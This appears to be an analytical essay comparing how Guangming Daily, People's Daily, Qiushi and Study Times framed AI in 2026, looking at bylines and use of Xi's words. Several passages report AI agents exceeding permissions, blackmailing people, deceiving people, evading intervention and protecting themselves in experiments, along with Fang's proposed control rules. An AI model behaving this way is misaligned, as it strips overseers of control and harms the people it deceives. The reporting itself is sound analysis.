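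The influence of the Politburo's 25 April 2025 study session on AI is easier to see. Lan's article opens with a quotation from it. In the newspaper, the influence shows in the wording. Liao's list of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response and Jiang's demand that AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" both match the official account of the session. Liao and Jiang may have picked up these phrases from later speeches, since such phrases stay in use for years. Lu, speaking in 2026, quotes a line of Xi's on studying and preventing potential risks that dates from a Politburo session in October 2018.

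On this evidence, the authors care more about the leader's words than about the regulations. That makes sense for theory articles, but it makes them less useful to anyone who wants to know how China regulates AI.

### Philosophers and think tanks

The sample has no AI essay that certainly ran on the philosophy page or the think-tank page, so it is harder to establish how the two pages' AI essays differ. In the podcast, Xia argues that AI has already said everything people can say clearly, and that human creation begins with what is hard to put into words but still needs to be expressed. 宋 and 卢's essay on think tanks is mostly practical advice. Judging by this related material, it would be natural for the philosophy page to print more arguments like Xia's and the think-tank page more practical advice. One essay can combine the two, though, as Jiang's printed essay goes from Marx's theory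 of human nature to the duties of software deployers in eight paragraphs.

### Is AI only a tool?

Cai's essay, which Guangming's theory channel reprinted from *Chinese Social Sciences Today* in June 2026, departs most clearly from the official wording. Jiang insists that AI has no purposes of its own, whereas Cai thinks intelligent robots are changing from tools into autonomous agents, and that people should stop judging them by human frailties such as the capacity for tears or pain.

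Cai's argument depends on the concept of 认知坎陷, roughly a "cognitive hollow", a channel that human attention has worn over time and that guides later thinking. Money, law and scientific theories are examples. A language model inherits thousands of these from human writing, including the ideas of a continuing identity and of a moral contract. According to Cai, this gives the model a consistency that goes beyond any single algorithm, and he describes this consistency as purposiveness from within.

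He doesn't regard machines as the equals of people. He suggests that humans first separate "me" from "not me" through the physical shock of touch in the womb, and later learn to strip experience down to physical laws. AI recombines what people have already found. Borrowing from Laozi, he writes that AI excels at learning, which adds something every day, while human insight comes from taking away.

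Cai's argument is weak where it infers purpose from consistency. A model that has learned the idea of a promise may write consistently about promises without aiming to keep one, and Cai offers no test for telling consistency from purpose. Still, he asks a question that Jiang answers only by definition. Liu's 2023 manuscript went further, proposing to negotiate values with AI.

Fang's lecture, which the website reported on 23 November 2026, suggests that the safety question does not depend on who is right. He sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but he says that if an agent can plan, and its goal carries more weight than the restrictions on it, it will treat human intervention as an obstacle and may deceive people or seize resources. He cites experiments in which AI agents exceeded their permissions or tried to blackmail people. Liao and Jiang leave out this account of loss of control, which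 applies equally to a "tool" and a "subject". The print press can cover the topic too. A People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi of CAS about superintelligence for a piece in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

Fang blames reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, and contrasts it with older training methods that he thinks take correct procedure into account. He overstates the contrast, because the older methods also score a model on its output. His main point still holds, since a reward that ignores how the agent reached its goal does nothing to keep it within the limits.

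He proposes four rules. An AI may plan, but it must not rewrite its ultimate goals. It may improve itself, but not approve its own upgrades. It may use resources, but not set up a cycle of expansion, and it may call on software tools, but not widen its own permissions. The rules on upgrades and permissions look fairly easy to enforce, because people can control the approvals and passwords. The rule on ultimate goals is much harder to enforce, because somebody has to know what those goals are.

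## How the pages differ from People's Daily, Study Times and Qiushi

Guangming Daily has a reputation as the more academic and less political of the central Party papers. Its three essays on Xi's July speech do not look very independent, but they could be more independent than what other Party publications printed on the same subject. The obvious publications to compare are People's Daily (人民日报), Study Times (学习时报) and Qiushi (求是, "seeking truth").

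### Owners, rank and readers

People's Daily is the daily newspaper of the Central Committee and holds full ministerial rank, one step above Guangming Daily. Its readers are officials and Party members in every field, and other newspapers follow its wording on sensitive matters.

Study Times belongs to the Central Party School and comes out three times a week, mainly for officials and the people who teach them. The school has full ministerial rank, but the newspaper is one of its units and presumably ranks well below the other publications.

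Qiushi is the Central Committee's twice-monthly theoretical journal. Lists of Party institutions usually give it the same rank as People's Daily. Nearly every issue opens with a text by Xi.

A weekly digest for political study from Beijing Normal University (2026) is slight evidence of how much rank matters. Its issues of 20 July, 17 August and late August list nine recommended articles: four from Qiushi's website, three from the state news agency Xinhua and two from People's Daily. None come from Guangming Daily or Study Times, though universities may well study Guangming Daily's articles too, as its merit file says.

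### People's Daily on the conference

The World AI Conference is a yearly trade fair and forum that China also uses for diplomacy. In 2026 it ran in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, together with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Science and Technology Daily's *China Contributes to Global AI Governance* (2026) presents the event as an answer to a widening gap between countries and a shortage of global rules. In his opening speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) recalled the meeting at Dartmouth College seventy years earlier where the term "artificial intelligence" first came up.

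People's Daily printed two scholarly essays about the speech on its theory page in late August. The first, on 20 August, was by Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University and one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, and Chen Ying, a research fellow at CASS. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) starts from Xi's statement that China provides "international public goods" in AI, and sorts Chinese policy into four kinds: regulatory experience, open-source models, the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and help for developing countries. Each of the four sections opens with a quotation from Xi's speech.

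Economists call something a "public good" if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A model that anyone can download comes close to this, but the 5,000 training places that China has promised developing countries over five years do not, because they can run out. Xue and Chen never define the term, so their four kinds of public good are more a way of presenting policy than an argument about it.

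They are more specific about risk, though, than Liao or Jiang in Guangming Daily. They write that a system whose goals depart from human intentions could do severe and unpredictable damage if people cannot step in quickly. They add that AI systems in experiments have deceived people, evaded intervention and tried to protect themselves, mostly in simulations so far. They also point out that many applications rest on similar underlying models, so one flaw could make them all fail together. They don't name any of the experiments, and most of their remedies are general, such as sharing information and regulating by level of risk.

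The second essay, on 26 August, is more purely an explanation of policy. Chen Zhimin (2026), in *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance*, divides China's contribution into vision, institutions and action, and quotes Xi in eight places. Chen, a vice president of Fudan University, warns that algorithms must not displace human judgement or be used to manipulate society, but he relies on Xi's words for most other risks.

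The habit of starting from Xi predates the conference. *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier People's Daily essay by the engineer Gao Wen, also begins with the Party leadership and quotes Xi in the first paragraph. The headline includes an instruction to "deeply comprehend" Xi's remarks on AI.

### Conversations with scholars

People's Daily allows more variety when it prints conversations between scholars. In the spring or early summer of 2026, before the conference, its theory page printed one between Xue, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan. In the translation by the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, all three largely support official policy but doubt that it will be easy to carry out.

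Xue says that countries disagree about which risks matter and where to draw red lines, and that overlapping international bodies have produced a "maze of rules". Tang worries that governments will depend on AI for advice while a few companies control the models and the data. He also says that AI cannot be completely neutral in its values because it learns from human language, a view closer to Jiang's than to Liao's. Song says that some poorer countries are not very interested in global governance because AI has not yet affected them much, and that large companies distrust a system led by governments.

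The conversation looks a little less political in English than in Chinese because the translation omits the quotations from Xi that open Song's answer on geopolitical barriers and Tang's on poorer countries. Anyone who compares newspapers through translations could easily mistake such omissions for a difference in editorial policy.

The frankest discussion of risk came in an interview with Xue that People's Daily published at the end of July, possibly only online. In Pekingnology's translation, *Let's Talk It Through* (2026), he sorts risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He says misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, and calls loss of control the most concerning. He also mentions growing concern that the most advanced models may have entered a dangerous phase, and says more people in the industry are asking whether to pause.

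The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, asks whether a pause could work. Xue does not answer directly. He describes a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, so nobody can know how capable it will become. He says people must avoid reaching that stage but does not say how.

This was still an interview for a Party newspaper. Yang asks what global AI governance reveals about Chinese Communists and brings up their interest in relativity when they were based in Yan'an. Xue praises Xi's foresight and the Party's capacity to learn. But he uses his own wording for the relationship between people and machines, calling AI a possible "partner" and saying that humans are not its masters, although they must keep ultimate control. Three weeks later, his essay with Chen Ying quoted Xi's description of AI as a trustworthy "tool".

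### One scholar in several places

Xue had also spoken abroad about the gravest risks. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he joined American and Chinese scholars on 30 April at a public meeting on Capitol Hill, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, where the scholars warned of potential existential risks from AI. The August essay doesn't use the word "existential" or mention a pause or self-improvement.

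The August essay reuses some of Xue's earlier material. It gives the same four causes for the difficulties of developing countries, in the same order, as he gave in the theory-page conversation: weak education and research, too few trained people, limited technical capacity and poor digital infrastructure. So the quotations from Xi are partly a frame for points Xue was already making, and a scholar who opens in heavily official language may still have something of his own to say.

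The essay, the interview and the Washington meeting probably differ more because of format and audience than because Xue changed his mind, so his theory-page essay probably doesn't show the full range of what he thinks, or of what People's Daily will print.

### What a research-centre byline means

Chen Ying signs as a special research fellow of the CASS centre for research on Xi Jinping Thought. Chen Zhimin lists his university post, his directorship of an AI governance centre and his fellowship at the Fudan branch of Shanghai's Xi Jinping Thought research centre. Liao, writing in Guangming Daily, also has a title of this kind.

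The Party congress of October 2017 wrote Xi Jinping Thought into the Party's constitution, and in December the leadership approved the first ten centres and institutes to study it. CASS and Shanghai each got one. These centres and institutes organise research, meetings and articles, and many of their fellows are scholars whose regular jobs are elsewhere.

The title indicates that the author takes part in the organised work of explaining the leader's doctrine, and readers can expect an essay in that style. It does not show that the centre commissioned, wrote or approved the article. The author need not be a specialist in doctrine, since Chen Zhimin and Liao both hold senior posts in international affairs.

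Authors can also leave out their doctrinal titles. When Chen Zhimin wrote *AI for good, co-creating the future* (2026) for CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, the editor's note introduced him as a vice president of Fudan and head of the AI governance centre. Presumably a foreign audience would find the doctrinal title puzzling or off-putting, while on a theory page it adds political standing.

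### Qiushi and Study Times

The most philosophical essay in the comparison, Wen Ping's *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool", 2026), ran in Qiushi. It opens with new kinds of AI and the worries they cause: people may give up their own judgement, work may shrink to labelling data, and real images may become hard to tell from fakes. Wen Ping then attacks the belief that algorithms can and should run business, society and government.

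Wen first argues from Marx, who saw machines as products and extensions of human powers, and then asks for clearer laws, ethics review at every stage, company liability and better public understanding of AI. Wen's second argument draws on the *Book of Changes*, an ancient Chinese classic, which distinguishes the Way (道) from the implement (器). Wen takes this to mean that an implement is useful only while the Way guides it. Wen also reads Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel as a warning against valuing people for a single function.

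The weak point of Wen's essay is its account of the opposing view. Wen names nobody who thinks algorithms should design institutions, and blames the attitude on Western "instrumental rationalism", although officials and companies anywhere may be tempted to replace their own judgment with a score. Still, Wen argues for a position and quotes Xi only in the last paragraph. Jiang's essay in Guangming Daily defends much the same view of AI as a tool, but presents it as an explanation of a sentence by Xi. Timing may account for some of the difference, because Wen's essay came out on 15 July, two days before the speech.

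"Wen Ping" (文平) is a pen name, so readers cannot tell whether a scholar, an editor or a group wrote the essay. People's Daily similarly used the signature Huan Yu Ping (2026) on a commentary about the coming conference on 14 July. The last character of each name sounds like the Chinese word for "comment" (评).

Qiushi's other AI articles from 2026 are closer to policy. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu Xiaohui, 2026), on the state of AI and international competition, begins with the Central Committee and Xi's instructions. Yu heads a state research academy for information and communications technology. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the industry by the journal's economics editors and another institute, opens with AI's effect on the economy.

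Study Times is the hardest of the three to compare with Guangming Daily. The closest available example appeared on its front page on 25 May, nearly two months before the conference. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026) has a different subject, social sciences that rely on Chinese concepts. Zhang Donggang signs as Party secretary of Renmin University, and in the second sentence he moves from the spread of generative AI to a quotation from Xi on the value of philosophy and the social sciences. The quotation comes from a speech of May 2016, so the essay may have marked the speech's tenth anniversary. The byline and the quotation suggest an official audience and a doctrinal purpose, but the essay is not evidence of how Study Times treats AI risk.

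### Is Guangming Daily the more academic paper?

The table sets the essays closest to the conference beside one another.

| Essay | Signed as | Opening | Main risks | Use of Xi's words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Chen, People's Daily | Dean; fellow of a Xi Jinping Thought centre | Xi's speech | Deception, loss of control, shared flaws, global gap | At the head of every section | Explains policy |
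| Chen Zhimin, People's Daily | University vice president; fellow of a Xi Jinping Thought centre | Xi's speech | Manipulation, displaced human judgement, global gap | In eight places | Explains policy |
| Wen Ping, Qiushi | Pen name | New technology and public worries | Lost judgement, fakes, unaccountable algorithms | Last paragraph | Argues a thesis |
| Zheng, Guangming Daily | University Party secretary and engineer | Xi's speech, within two paragraphs | Unreliable systems, global gap | Early | Argues a thesis |
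| Liao, Guangming Daily | Institute director; post at a Xi Jinping Thought centre | World changes, then Xi's speech | Misuse, faulty models, monopoly | Early, with borrowed phrases | Mostly explains policy |
| Jiang, Guangming Daily | Lecturer in Marxism | World changes, then Xi's speech | Lost judgement, opaque and biased algorithms | Opening, middle and end | Explains policy through Marx |

The reputation is only partly deserved on this subject. The People's Daily essays follow Xi's speech more closely, and Zheng's argument about a model's best and worst results is more original than anything in Chen Zhimin's essay. But Guangming Daily's essays start from the same speech, professors write for both papers, and none of these essays criticises Chinese policy. Liao complains about "individual countries" that hold others back, and Xue and Chen make a very similar complaint. The Qiushi essay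 has more philosophy than any of the three in Guangming Daily, and People's Daily has the better discussion of loss of control.

Like Guangming Daily, People's Daily covers ordinary ethical worries about AI. In *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, published in the overseas edition, the reporter Wang Meihua (2026) discusses students who let AI do their thinking. Wang compares this to eating bread that somebody else has chewed, and fears a generation of 知道分子, people who merely know things. The word is a pun on 知识分子 ("intellectuals"), the readers for whom Guangming Daily says it publishes.

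These six essays show that Guangming Daily is not always the more academic or less political paper, but they are too few to show how the publications differ on average. The selection is probably biased too. Universities and newsletters translated most of the People's Daily and Qiushi pieces, and presumably chose ones they found important or interesting. A fair test would compare every AI essay that each publication printed over a year, including months when Xi gave no speech on the subject.

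Guangming Daily might well do better on such a test, because its eight academic weeklies have far more room for specialised scholarship than a single theory page. The reputation probably comes from those weeklies, and it is a poor guide to what the paper prints in the weeks after a leader's speech.
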